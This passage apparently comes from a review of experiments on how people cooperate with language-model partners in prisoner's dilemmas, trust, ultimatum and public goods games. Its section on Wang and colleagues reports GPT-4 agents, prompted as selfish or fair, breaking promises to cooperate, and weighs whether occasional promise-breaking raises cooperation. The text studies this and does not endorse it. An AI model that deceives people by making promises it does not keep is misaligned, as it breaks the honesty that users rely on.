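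### Why the March conclusion changed

In March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same participants, that people cooperate with an AI but don't trust it as they trust one another. In that earlier version of their paper, they compared the 126 people who had talked to GPT-5.2 with human pairs from Dvorak and Fehrler's data. In the last three games, the human pairs cooperated in 94% of rounds after one conversation and in 99% when they talked before every round. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 stayed at about 82%.

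By October, Anwar and Georgalos had added games without conversation and their own human pairs, who cooperated in only 76% of rounds. By their calculation, Dvorak and Fehrler's participants had cooperated in 90% under the same rules for talking, even though the random errors in that experiment should have made cooperation harder. A selfish player in that experiment had to see at least a 40% chance that her partner was playing grim trigger for doing the same to be in her interest, compared with 27% in Anwar and Georgalos's game. The gap they found in March, which they declined to interpret in October, therefore probably had more to do with differences between the two experiments than between humans and AI.

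The two versions also seem to measure cooperation differently. The March version's overall rates for GPT-5.2, 81% and 83%, are the same as the October version's rates for joint cooperation, so the March version probably understated how often participants themselves cooperated.

### Which strategies people followed

Anwar and Georgalos estimated strategies by asking how well each one would explain a participant's choices. Suppose that she cooperates in all five rounds of a game and that her partner defects only in the second. Always cooperating fits all five of her choices. Tit-for-tat would have defected in round three, so it fits only if she made one mistake. Grim trigger would have defected in rounds three, four and five, which makes three mistakes. If people make a mistake in 5% of rounds, the chance of seeing her choices under each strategy is:

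- always cooperating: 0.95⁵, or about 77%
- tit-for-tat: 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 4%
- grim trigger: 0.95² × 0.05³, or about 0.01%

Always cooperating is therefore 19 times as likely as tit-for-tat to produce this record. More generally, if a share πₖ of the population follows strategy k and people make mistakes at rate e, the probability of one participant's choices is

Σₖ πₖ (1 − e)ᵐ eⁿ,

where m is the number of her choices that fit strategy k and n is the number that don't. The researchers multiplied these probabilities together for all participants and looked for the shares and the error rate that made the result as large as possible.

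When people talked before every round, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation with GPT-5.2 and tit-for-tat with a human. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so participants had few occasions to retaliate, and many of them might have answered a defection in kind. Human partners defected more often, so there was more evidence of how participants responded to defection. The difference in strategies may therefore not mean that people were more forgiving towards the AI.

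The March version gives an idea of how unstable the estimates are. Among participants who talked to GPT-5.2 before every round, the estimated share of unconditional cooperators was 40% over all seven games but 12% over the last three. In Dvorak and Fehrler's data on games between humans, the share was 71% over the last three games, so by the March estimates people treated one another more leniently than they treated the AI.

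Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies GPT-5.2 followed. After a single conversation, grim trigger's estimated share was 43% over all games and 10% over the last three. The model started each game afresh and couldn't learn from earlier ones, so, as they point out, only the participants' behaviour can explain the difference. The estimates for participants presumably also depend on their partners' behaviour.

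### Promises and threats to a machine

People talked to GPT-5.2 in a more businesslike way than they talked to one another. They proposed cooperation in about 70% of conversations with the model and 31% of conversations with a human. In the March analysis, participants asked about GPT-5.2's strategy in about 7% of their messages to it, while Dvorak and Fehrler's participants asked about each other's in less than 1%. When people had one conversation per game, emotional and social messages were about half as common with the model as with a human (8% against 17%). When they talked before every round, these messages were almost equally common with both (about 11%).

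Speakers almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out threats only about half the time. Anwar and Georgalos classified 200 conversations by hand to check their coding of the messages. In these conversations, speakers who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept the promise in 94 of 97 cases, and those who threatened to punish a defection did so in 14 of 23. A computer program applying the same coding rules found that threats were carried out in 9 of 19 cases. The researchers coded both sides of each conversation, so some of these promises and threats were presumably the model's own.

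The numbers for threats are small because a threat can be tested only if the partner defects. People may also have good reasons not to carry out a threat, because it has already failed once the partner defects, and retaliating against a partner who plays grim trigger or tit-for-tat can deprive both players of further rounds of cooperation.

Anwar and Georgalos see support for the idea, from the 1990s, that discussion increases cooperation because people make commitments and then feel bound to honour them. They think this holds even when the promise is made to a machine. Their evidence fits the idea but doesn't establish it, because people who already plan to cooperate are more likely to say so, and most participants cooperated with a cooperative partner anyway. Testing whether the promise itself binds people would require choosing at random who gets to make one.

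People may also give less weight to a promise from an AI. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2023 study by Bogliacino and colleagues in which AI-generated promises were more common than human ones, but people found each one less believable. Overall trust was about the same.

### Talking before a one-shot game

A chatbot can't back up its words by retaliating when a game has only one round, as it could in a repeated game. Talk can then work only by changing what people expect or how bad they would feel about defecting. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 192 people played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a human or a language model, and half of them could communicate first. People cooperated with the language model about 10 to 15 percentage points less than with a human, and communication increased cooperation equally with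 both.

Niszczota and colleagues report that communication increased the likelihood of cooperation by 88%. This could mean an increase in either the probability or the odds. If half of the participants cooperated without communication, an 88% increase in the probability would bring the rate to 94%, while an 88% increase in the odds would bring it to 65%. The figure can't mean 88 percentage points, because cooperation would have had to start at 12% or lower, and they describe it as high.

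The finding that communication helped equally with both partners is also less precise than it sounds. If the researchers divided participants evenly, there were 48 in each of the four groups. With groups that small, the experiment could have missed a 20-point difference, in either direction, between the gain from communicating with humans and the gain from communicating with the language model. It is safer to conclude that talking to a language model helped, and that a machine penalty remained afterwards.

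In another experiment, Niszczota and colleagues had 100 people each play 30 rounds against a human, an older kind of bot and a GPT model that chose its moves live. Again, people cooperated somewhat less with the language model than with a human. They cooperated more with the model if they had already played against a human, so the size of the gap in this kind of experiment depends partly on which partner comes first.

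### Agents that keep or break their word

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when machines make promises and differ in how well they keep them. In spring 2024, they had 1,152 students at five Chinese universities play ten prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new partner. Half knew from the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", while the other half read that partners could be either.

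An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), describes the set-up in more detail. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages, with up to a minute to write each. The machines were GPT-4 agents with one of three characters. The cooperative agent cared about its partner's points and feelings and tried to help. The selfish agent cared only about its own points. The fair agent tried to earn as much as it could but also valued fairness and its partner's interests, though less than its own. The prompts asked every agent to write persuasive messages, but none told it to cooperate, to defect or to keep its promises.

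The table compares each agent with a human partner, for students who knew what they were playing with.

| | Fair agent | Cooperative agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students' cooperation** | No significant difference | Lower by 0.52 standard deviations | Lower by 0.97 standard deviations |
| **Agent's promises** | Sometimes broken | Kept almost without exception | Frequently broken |
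| **Rated trustworthiness** | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| **Rated intelligence** | Similar | Lower | Similar |

Only the fair agent received about as much cooperation as humans did. The difference was not significant, but with 144 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Even a gap that size would be clearly smaller than the other two.

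Students treated the fair, cooperative and selfish agents differently, but the agents' messages can't explain why. All three types said they would cooperate in more than 99% of cases, compared with 83% for humans, so students couldn't tell from a message whether a machine was honest. They could only learn from each round's results whether the machines in their session tended to keep their word.

Students agreed on mutual cooperation with the fair agent in 87.5% of rounds, and with humans and the other agents in roughly 80% (inferred from the differences Wang and colleagues report). They typically defected despite these agreements. They broke their promises least often with humans, followed by the fair agent, the cooperative agent and the selfish agent. Students cooperated about as much with the fair agent as with humans, even though they were less likely to keep a promise to it. Their more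 frequent agreements with the fair agent may have partly made up for the broken promises.

Anwar and Georgalos's participants almost always kept their promises, probably in large part because they would meet the same partner again. In Wang and colleagues' study, a student who broke a promise to an agent gained ten points if the agent cooperated, and never played with it again.

### What the ratings can explain

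After the ten rounds, students rated all three agents as less capable of feeling than humans. They rated the fair agent about as high in agency as a human, and the cooperative agent higher. They also rated both of these agents as more trustworthy, likable, fair and cooperative than the human partners, but the human partners were a low standard for comparison because they had often promised to cooperate and then defected.

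Students rated the cooperative agent as more trustworthy and more cooperative than a human, but they cooperated with it less. A lack of trust can't explain this, and neither can a failure to see the agent's goodwill, at least by the end of the game. The students seem to have exploited the agent, the same pattern that Karpus and colleagues found with simple programs. They also thought it less intelligent than a human, perhaps because it kept its promises to people who broke theirs.

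Wang and colleagues then examined which answers correlated with cooperation. The strongest predictor by far was a student's estimate of how often other students had cooperated. This relationship was probably about equally strong with agents and with humans. Its z value was higher with agents (19.0) than with humans (10.4), but the groups with agents had three times as many students, and a relationship of the same strength produces a larger z in a larger sample.

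With human partners, the next best predictors of cooperation were how trustworthy the partner seemed and how clearly they wrote. With agents, the next best predictors were how intelligent and how fair the agent seemed, and trustworthiness was not a significant predictor. Students who cooperated also tended to find the agents' messages less concise.

These correlations don't show what caused students to cooperate. A student who had cooperated for ten rounds may have assumed that others did the same, just as cooperators in the study by He and colleagues expected more cooperation from everyone. She may also have described her partner as intelligent because the games had gone well. Wang and colleagues didn't ask students to predict their partner's move before each round, and they suggest doing so in future work.

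The estimates do help explain how the fair agent could match humans overall. Students who played with it gave higher estimates of how much other students cooperated than any other group, including students with human partners. But among students who gave similar estimates, those with human partners cooperated at least as much as those with agents. For instance, among students who thought that 40% to 60% of choices were cooperative, those with human partners cooperated significantly more than those with any of the agents. Students with the fair agent thus seem to have seen cooperation as more normal, which offset a machine penalty that still existed.

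Telling students that they were playing with machines also seems to have widened the gap in cooperation. When they knew, they cooperated with the cooperative agent 0.52 standard deviations less than with humans, compared with 0.19 less when they had read only that partners could be humans or machines. Most of them could still tell which they had met, so knowing for certain from the start may make it easier to exploit a partner. Uncertainty could also have narrowed the gap by making students cooperate less with humans they suspected of being machines.

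### Whether breaking promises helps

Across the three agents, students cooperated most with agents that broke a few of their promises. In the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to the data, cooperation peaks when an agent breaks about 18% of its promises and falls to a low level when it breaks most of them.

The curve doesn't show that a chatbot should lie now and then, because it combines agents with three different characters. Most of those that never broke a promise were cooperative agents, while most of those that occasionally broke one were fair agents, which also wrote different messages. Meeting many defectors may also have led agents to break promises, since they reviewed the results of earlier rounds before choosing. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations.

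The agents' written reasoning suggests why they broke promises. Game theory experts who read it found that when fair agents defected, it was mostly because their partner might defect or because they might end up with less. Selfish agents mostly defected whatever they expected their partner to do. A model's written reasoning isn't necessarily what determined its choice, but the fair agents' reasons match their behavior. When GPT-4 agents played one another, the fair ones cooperated more with cooperative partners and less with selfish ones.

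Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why the fair agent succeeded. Many people are willing to cooperate with strangers but stop when others take advantage of them, and the fair agent behaved similarly. Students may therefore have applied the same norms to it as to people, whereas an agent that always cooperated didn't behave like anybody they knew.

The payoffs in a single round can't explain the preference for the fair agent. Defecting earned a student 10 points more than cooperating if her partner cooperated and 30 more if it defected, so an agent that sometimes broke its word gave her more reason to defect. But students may not have thought of the ten machines as ten separate partners. A student who assumed that one program was behind them all could have taken a broken promise as a response to her own earlier defection and concluded that it was wiser to cooperate.

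### Why one cooperative machine did well and another did badly

Participants cooperated much less with Wang and colleagues' cooperative agent than with a human, even though it kept its promises. Anwar and Georgalos's GPT-5.2 also did what it said it would, and it received at least as much cooperation as a human. The experiments differ in many ways, including the country, the model and its instructions, but the most obvious explanation for the different results is that only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

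A student who always defected against the cooperative agent earned 800 points over ten rounds instead of 700. The extra 100 points were worth only six yuan, on top of average earnings of about 63 yuan, but there was no risk in taking them. GPT-5.2 was reliable in that it followed a rule, usually tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but those rules punish defection, so a participant who took advantage of it in one round usually lost more in the rounds that followed.

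This also helps explain why a single conversation was enough. Participants who couldn't talk to GPT-5.2 had to find out by trial and error that it would cooperate first and retaliate later, and many of them kept defecting at their own expense. Those who could talk to it could learn this from its messages. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the model needed only an opportunity to agree on a rule and then follow it, without emotional language or repeated reassurance.

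If retaliation is what matters, a language model should lose much of this advantage in a single round, however well it talks. Niszczota and colleagues' one-shot game fits this prediction, since people still cooperated less with the language model than with a human after communicating. The fair agent is harder to explain this way, because it matched human partners even though students read that they would never meet the same partner twice. A more direct test would be to instruct GPT-5.2 to cooperate unconditionally in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game. If participants then began to defect as often as Wang and colleagues' students did, that would mean they had been cooperating to avoid punishment and not to keep a promise.

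## When the model acts for someone else or joins a group

When a language model plays a game on somebody's behalf, the other player may not know who is responsible for its move, just as someone who gets a low offer from a lawyer may not know whether to resent the lawyer or the client. The move may reflect what the user wanted, how the developer trained the model, or nobody's wishes in particular. The other player may also hold it against the user that they let a model decide.

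Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested how people respond when ChatGPT takes over their partner's decision. The main experiment had 2,905 online participants, who broadly resembled the British population in age, gender and education. One player in each pair had ChatGPT's support and kept whatever its choices earned. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT made these choices after receiving the same instructions as the participants.

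Everyone played five games, with and without support, and saw no results while playing. In most versions of the experiment, the player without support made two choices, one in case the partner decided for herself and one in case ChatGPT decided for her. The games included an ultimatum game over ten units of money and a trust game in which the second player could return up to six units. In the coordination game, each player named one of five planets, most often Earth, and both earned more if they named the same one.

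| | Partner decided | ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated** | 56% | 49% |
| **Stag hunt, cooperated** | 76% | 70% |
| **Trust game, first player sent money** | 74% | 62% |
| **Trust game, units the second player returned** | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| **Ultimatum game, units offered** | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| **Ultimatum game, smallest acceptable offer** | 4.12 | 4.17 |
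| **Coordination game, chose Earth** | 69% | 60% |

All seven differences are statistically significant, although the change in the smallest acceptable offer is tiny. The design may slightly exaggerate the other six, because asking someone for two answers side by side suggests that the answers should differ.

### Why the drop is puzzling

In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, most of the gap between generosity toward humans and generosity toward machines disappeared when a person received the machine's money. In the ChatGPT experiment, a person always received it. Two cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma earned five units each, while a lone cooperator earned one. Defecting against a cooperative ChatGPT therefore reduced another participant's earnings by four units, the same loss as if that participant had chosen to cooperate herself. Participants also didn't need to protect themselves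 against defection, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

But they had no way of knowing that, and afterwards they rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. Results from the stag hunt suggest that this distrust affected their choices. In that game, two cooperators earned eight units each, and a player who cooperated alone earned one. A defector earned five against a cooperator and four against another defector. With these payoffs, a player expects to earn more by cooperating only if she thinks her partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator in this game, lower expectations are the most likely reason for the drop in cooperation. By contrast, participants in Karpus and colleagues' 2021 study expected a simple program to cooperate in the stag hunt as often as a human.

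Some of the distrust was justified. ChatGPT often returned little when it played second in the trust game, so first players were right to be more cautious with it. It also rarely chose Earth in the coordination game. Goodwill hardly matters in that game, because both players want to match, and participants may simply have found it hard to guess which planet a chatbot would name.

Second players in the trust game returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to send them money. Distrust can't explain this, because second players have nothing to predict. Participants also said they cared less about equality when the AI decided. They may have felt they owed the person behind ChatGPT less because she had not chosen to trust them. But the effect is much smaller than in Karpus and colleagues' trust game, where second players shared with a machine less than half as often as with a human. Much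 of that difference may be because ChatGPT was playing for a person, although the two experiments also used different machines and payoffs.

If people judge the person behind the model, it should matter whether that person chose to delegate. In one version of the experiment, ChatGPT took over from the partner at random half the time, and in another the partner chose whether to delegate. Dvorak and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions in how prosocially people treated the model. They also combined all seven decisions into a 0-to-1 index of choices that tend to raise payoffs. When ChatGPT took over at random, the index was 0.69 towards a human and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. When partners chose whether to delegate, it was 0.71 towards a human and 0.63 towards ChatGPT, a gap twice as large. Participants may have given some credit to partners who decided for themselves, but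 the researchers didn't test whether the two gaps differed.

Other participants treated the model no better when it was personalized to its user. Users answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then played as a person with those preferences. The other participants thought this version matched its user's preferences somewhat more closely than the standard version, but still didn't think it represented the user adequately. Seven two-way choices give little detail about a person, so a model that had learned from a user's past decisions might do better.

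### Whether different norms apply to a model

People may treat a model's user differently because they think different rules apply when a model decides. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In their first experiment, 1,153 Britons rated each whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (1). Half read that a person had chosen the split, and the rest read that a person had delegated the decision to a language model. Participants could earn 50p by giving the most common answer, so their ratings show what they thought others would consider appropriate.

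An equal split got the highest rating whoever made it. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when they came from a model, including every split that gave the recipient £7 or less. The differences were small, at most 0.21 on a scale where neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart.

Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that people are harder on a model's selfish splits than on its generous ones. But the rating of the equal split also fell by 0.20, almost as much as the rating of any selfish split. People who only disliked stingy models would not have objected to an equal split, so some participants probably disliked having a model decide at all.

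These ratings concern what the model does, whereas the drop in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment concerns how people treat somebody whose decision a model has made. The second experiment, in which 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject various offers in an ultimatum game, comes closer to that. They didn't consider it any more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person. This is consistent with Dvorak and colleagues' finding that the smallest offer participants would accept barely changed.

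Participants did, however, think it more appropriate to reject a generous offer (six or more of the ten units) from a model than from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people find such generosity unfair to the person the model is acting for. If so, people remember that the model is acting for someone, which makes it harder to explain why they themselves are less generous to that person.

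Participants judged a model's own rejections much as they judged a human's, so they had no general objection to letting a model enforce fairness. People's behavior may still differ from what they consider appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2003 experiment in which people objected less to low offers from a computer than from a human, and a 2025 experiment in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often.

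### Delegating openly or in secret

In Dvorak and colleagues' study, participants delegated 38% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would know and 41% when the partner wouldn't. The small difference suggests that a few participants expected a bad reaction. When the partner would know, participants delegated 24% of decisions in the stag hunt and 51% of the first player's decisions in the trust game. Participants had to write a justification for every decision they made themselves, so some may have delegated just to save effort.

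A partner can't infer much about someone's intentions from her decision to delegate. Delegating doesn't necessarily make people more selfish. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent.

When delegation was secret, the other player made a single choice without knowing whether a person or ChatGPT had decided. Participants expected others to delegate often, yet they treated the unknown partner as they would a human, and their index was 0.71. If they had allowed for a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT, and treated it as participants did under open delegation, the index would have been about 0.68. The difference is small and involves different groups of people, but there is no sign that possibly facing a model reduced cooperation. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues'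 study, students' cooperation with the cooperative agent fell less when they had read only that their partners might be machines.

Another 647 people tried to pick out ChatGPT's decisions from pairs of human and AI decisions. When they saw just the choices, they did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time because ChatGPT always cooperated. When they could also read the justifications, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game, since ChatGPT's justifications were usually more technical. People may therefore not notice that a model is playing for someone unless they can also read its explanations.

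### When others may take advice from a model

A person can also consult a model but make the decision herself. Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, gave one player in each pair a chatbot based on Llama 3 and told both players about it. Of the players without the chatbot, 34% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 36% of players in the same role when neither player had a chatbot.

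Players with the chatbot cooperated 28% of the time, compared with 48% without one. The difference wasn't statistically significant with about 50 pairs in each group, but it is large enough to be worth studying further. Their partners didn't foresee it, predicting cooperation 36% of the time when the other player had a chatbot and 39% when nobody did.

Shen and colleagues also report that people saw assisted players as more competitive and less warm. The evidence on competitiveness is that players without the chatbot saw AI-assisted people as more competitive than players with it did. The evidence on warmth is weaker, because first players in the trust game gave lower warmth ratings than second players even when neither had a chatbot.

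Advice had a clearer effect in a German experiment on groups. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) used a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to more players. Each of four players had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared account. A kept token earned its owner one coin, while a contributed token earned every group member 0.4 coins. Contributing a token cost the player 0.6 coins but earned the group 1.6 in total. Each player earned 32 coins if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if everyone kept everything.

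The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half of them read that the same rule applied to the rest of their group, and contributed 9.53 tokens on average. The others read that some group members might decide with the help of AI, and contributed 7.39, or 22% less. All the players were human in both cases, and nobody knew whether anyone had asked a chatbot.

Participants expected slightly smaller contributions from group members who might use AI (7.28 tokens instead of 7.79), but the difference wasn't significant. Their estimate of what others would consider an appropriate contribution fell much more, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. They also felt less close to these group members. The possibility of AI advice seems to have weakened their sense of obligation more than their confidence that others would contribute. They reported these beliefs after choosing, so they may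 partly have been justifying a low contribution.

Chatbots gave inconsistent advice. When Atella-Suri and Kube described the game to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant 100 times, it recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 cases and everything in 54. A participant who knew that a group member had consulted a chatbot, but not which one, could hardly have predicted the effect of its advice.

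In a second game, everybody's earnings from a joint project depended on whoever put in the least effort. People put in less effort when others might use AI, 10.4 hours instead of 12.6. The researchers had expected AI to help, because they thought players with good advice would see the benefit of all choosing high effort. This game gives nobody a reason to work less than the rest of the group, so the drop looks more like lost confidence in others, and participants did expect significantly less effort from them.

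These results conflict with Dvorak and colleagues' finding that uncertainty about ChatGPT did no harm. One difference is that participants in the Bonn study could not use AI while others might be using it, whereas all of Dvorak and colleagues' participants had a turn with ChatGPT. Some of the Bonn participants may have resented the unequal rule more than the AI. Researchers could test this by giving the other players a different advantage, such as a human adviser. The public goods game result is also fragile, since it reached significance only with a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

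### An AI that nobody can single out

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people and a simple program, not a language model, played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared account. The total grew by half and was split equally among the four. Participants read either that the fourth player was a human or that it was an AI. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. After each round, participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings.

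The label made almost no difference among the 236 participants. Those with a supposed AI in their group contributed 0.4 fewer tokens per round (90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more). Mutzner and colleagues could rule out a difference of five tokens, the smallest they thought would matter, but they chose that threshold after registering their plan. They also treated participants as independent, although three people in each group reacted to the same totals, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

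People contributed more after rounds in which others had contributed more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that participants responded to the group's behaviour, regardless of how one member was labelled. But the program's behaviour had no significant effect either, and a program that contributed 100 tokens every round did not clearly raise other people's contributions compared with one that contributed nothing. The experiment therefore shows that the label mattered little, but not that an AI's good conduct can make up for it.

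The rules of the game help explain both results. Participants couldn't tell which contributions came from the fourth player, so they couldn't easily reward or punish that player's choices. They also couldn't withhold money from the AI alone, because every token a participant kept cost each of the other players, including the two humans, 0.375 tokens. Someone who would happily exploit a machine might be less willing to do so at the expense of two people.

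The mix of humans and machines in a group may matter for the same reason. Mutzner and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which participants who believed that all their partners were machines did cooperate less. Letting group members punish one another raised cooperation, but the gap closed only when they could also reward one another.

After the group game, participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group. About half cooperated, and the earlier label made no significant difference here either. Both results depended on deception, since the supposed human was a program and the partner in the second game always cooperated. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted what they had read about their group, but excluding them didn't change the conclusion.

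### When conduct outweighs the label

*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of how people choose partners, with 675 participants in total. In each round, a participant called the selector had ten points to keep or give to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received triple the amount and could return any number of the 30 points. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question and read the answers. Some candidates were people and others were bots running on GPT-4o, with no instructions about how generous to be.

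In the first study, participants didn't know that any candidates were bots. The bots returned 19 points on average and the humans 11, so a selector who could tell them apart should nearly always have picked a bot. The bots' messages were more than twice as long as the humans', which should have helped selectors distinguish them. But selectors chose humans 53% of the time, which was no different from chance. They expected too little from the bots and, as the game went on, too much from the humans. By the last round they expected human candidates to return 13.7 points, but the actual average was 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people had credited humans with the bots' generosity.

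In the second study, everyone knew that some candidates could be bots, but only half of the groups saw which ones. Without labels, selectors again showed no preference. With labels, they chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but only 42% in the last five. By the final round, they expected 18 points from a bot and 13 from a human. Disclosure somewhat reduced trust in the bots at first, but it also let people learn which partners were generous. The early preference for humans and the later one for bots were each only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). However, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a fuller version of the work by the same researchers, reports the same pattern and covers three experiments with 975 people.

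A label can thus affect cooperation by prompting people to apply what they already believe about machines and by letting them link the behavior they see to a particular kind of partner. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study saw no results, so they could rely only on their prior beliefs. Selectors in Jiang and colleagues' study could replace those beliefs with experience in a few rounds. They had a good reason to act on that experience, because they earned more by choosing a generous partner, whether or not they thought the bots meant well.

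Good conduct is less likely to overcome the label when people can profit from taking advantage of it. Suppose Dvorak and colleagues had told participants, truthfully, that ChatGPT always cooperates. In the stag hunt, the gap should have closed, because the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting earned a participant two units more than cooperating if her partner defected, and three more if it cooperated. The information would have reassured those who defected out of distrust, but it would also have made defecting more profitable for anyone willing to exploit ChatGPT.

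## Familiarity with ChatGPT, past play and culture

The selectors in Jiang and colleagues' study learned within a few rounds that bots were generous partners. Many participants in such experiments today have also used chatbots for months or years outside the laboratory, and may already have opinions about them from asking ChatGPT for recipes or help with a letter.

"Familiarity" can mean at least three things here. The first is everyday use, which researchers usually measure by asking people how often they use a chatbot. The second is technical knowledge, such as knowing that a language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The third is experience of a particular partner, gained during the game. Someone may talk to ChatGPT every day without knowing how it works, and an engineer who could build a chatbot may not know whether the one she is playing against will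 retaliate.

There is no reason to expect daily conversation with a chatbot, technical knowledge and past play to have the same effect. Daily conversation could make a chatbot seem more like a person, or more like an ordinary appliance. Technical knowledge might make people doubt that a model has intentions behind its moves. Someone can learn how a partner behaves over ten rounds of play without changing her mind about whether it has intentions.

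### Everyday use and seeing a mind

In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could have conscious experiences, on a scale from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly yes). They also asked about other mental states, such as planning and feeling emotions, and about how often people used ChatGPT (University of Waterloo, *AI conscious most people say yes*). Two thirds chose a number above 1. More frequent users gave higher ratings.

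The two thirds of participants counted as attributing conscious experience to ChatGPT include anyone who chose 2 out of 100, and the average rating was about 26. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* therefore went too far in taking the result to mean that most people believe language models have conscious experiences just as humans do. When Colombatto and colleagues asked the same question a year later, half of the participants gave a rating of 6 or less.

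The researchers were surprised that people who used ChatGPT more tended to see it as more conscious. In an interview for McKenzie's *Tool or conscious entity?* (2024), Colombatto said they had expected frequent users to see it as a tool and think it less conscious. She also said they didn't know whether using ChatGPT more leads people to see it as conscious or whether people who already see it as conscious use it more.

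A third characteristic could also lead to both. Loneliness is a plausible one, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot and perhaps to hope that it feels something. Jacobs (2025), in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that loneliness predicted how much people thought language models could feel, but not how much they thought the models could plan and act. The strength of this link depended on people's prior exposure to the models. If loneliness does explain part of the correlation with use, persuading people to use ChatGPT more often wouldn't necessarily change what they think of it.

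The 2024 survey makes the original correlation harder to interpret. This time, Colombatto and colleagues asked their 410 participants separately about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, digital assistants such as Siri, and "social AI" (companion apps such as Replika). They measured how often people used each kind in eight steps, from never to more than once a day. The table shows how much the consciousness rating for ChatGPT changed with each step.

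| Type of AI | Change in rating per step of use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots** | +0.3 | −1.0 to +1.6 |
| **Digital assistants** | 0.0 | −1.3 to +1.2 |
| **Social AI** | +4.5 | +3.2 to +5.8 |

Someone who used social AI more than once a day would rate ChatGPT about 30 points higher than someone who had never used social AI, if their other habits were the same. Use of ChatGPT and similar chatbots no longer made a clear difference, although the interval includes a gap of up to 11 points between the heaviest users and people who had never tried one. Heavy ChatGPT users in the 2023 survey may have been more likely to use companion apps, and the apps may have accounted for the link.

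Self-selection is an even more obvious problem with companion apps. People presumably download Replika because they want something that seems to care about them, so many were probably already inclined to see a mind in a chatbot. Most participants in the 2024 survey had never used such an app.

The average rating fell from about 26 to 22 between the two surveys, while chatbots were becoming more common. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that differences between the samples explain the fall, rather than use making people more sceptical. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a Polish survey of 1,736 people using the same scale, 74% gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious. Doubts about ChatGPT's mind have therefore not simply spread as the public has become used to it.

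### Exposure in an experiment

In *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), people rated ChatGPT as having more of a mind after seeing just three of its replies. The paper links the size of the increase to people's general tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human. Because the researchers chose what people saw, the increase can't be due to heavier use by people who already thought ChatGPT had a mind.

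Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) revisited exposure and individual differences in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*. In a summary for Psychology Today, they write that people's perceptions of AI change with experience, and that familiarity may make chatbots seem less like tools and more like social actors in some contexts.

However, reading a few replies is very different from using a chatbot for two years. A first conversation may impress people who expected much less, as a video of less than five minutes did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. After hundreds of conversations, they will also have seen the chatbot invent a reference or forget what they told it. Short exposure raises ratings of the chatbot's mind, but this doesn't show whether the ratings stay high with longer use.

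In the 2024 survey, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which participants would complete the advice task before rating ChatGPT. Those who had just answered 40 questions with advice labelled as ChatGPT's gave it an average consciousness rating of 24, compared with 19 for those who rated it first. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045), and a Bayesian analysis gave no real evidence for it. Any effect of a short advice session is therefore small at best.

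There is less evidence about technical knowledge. More educated participants in the Polish survey were slightly more sceptical about ChatGPT's consciousness, and the paper suggests that people see consciousness in language models partly because they don't understand how the models work. But education level is a weak measure of that understanding, since a degree in law or history doesn't cover how language models work. A better test would be to teach randomly chosen participants about the technology and see whether they judge the same defection differently from the rest.

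### Whether regular users behave differently

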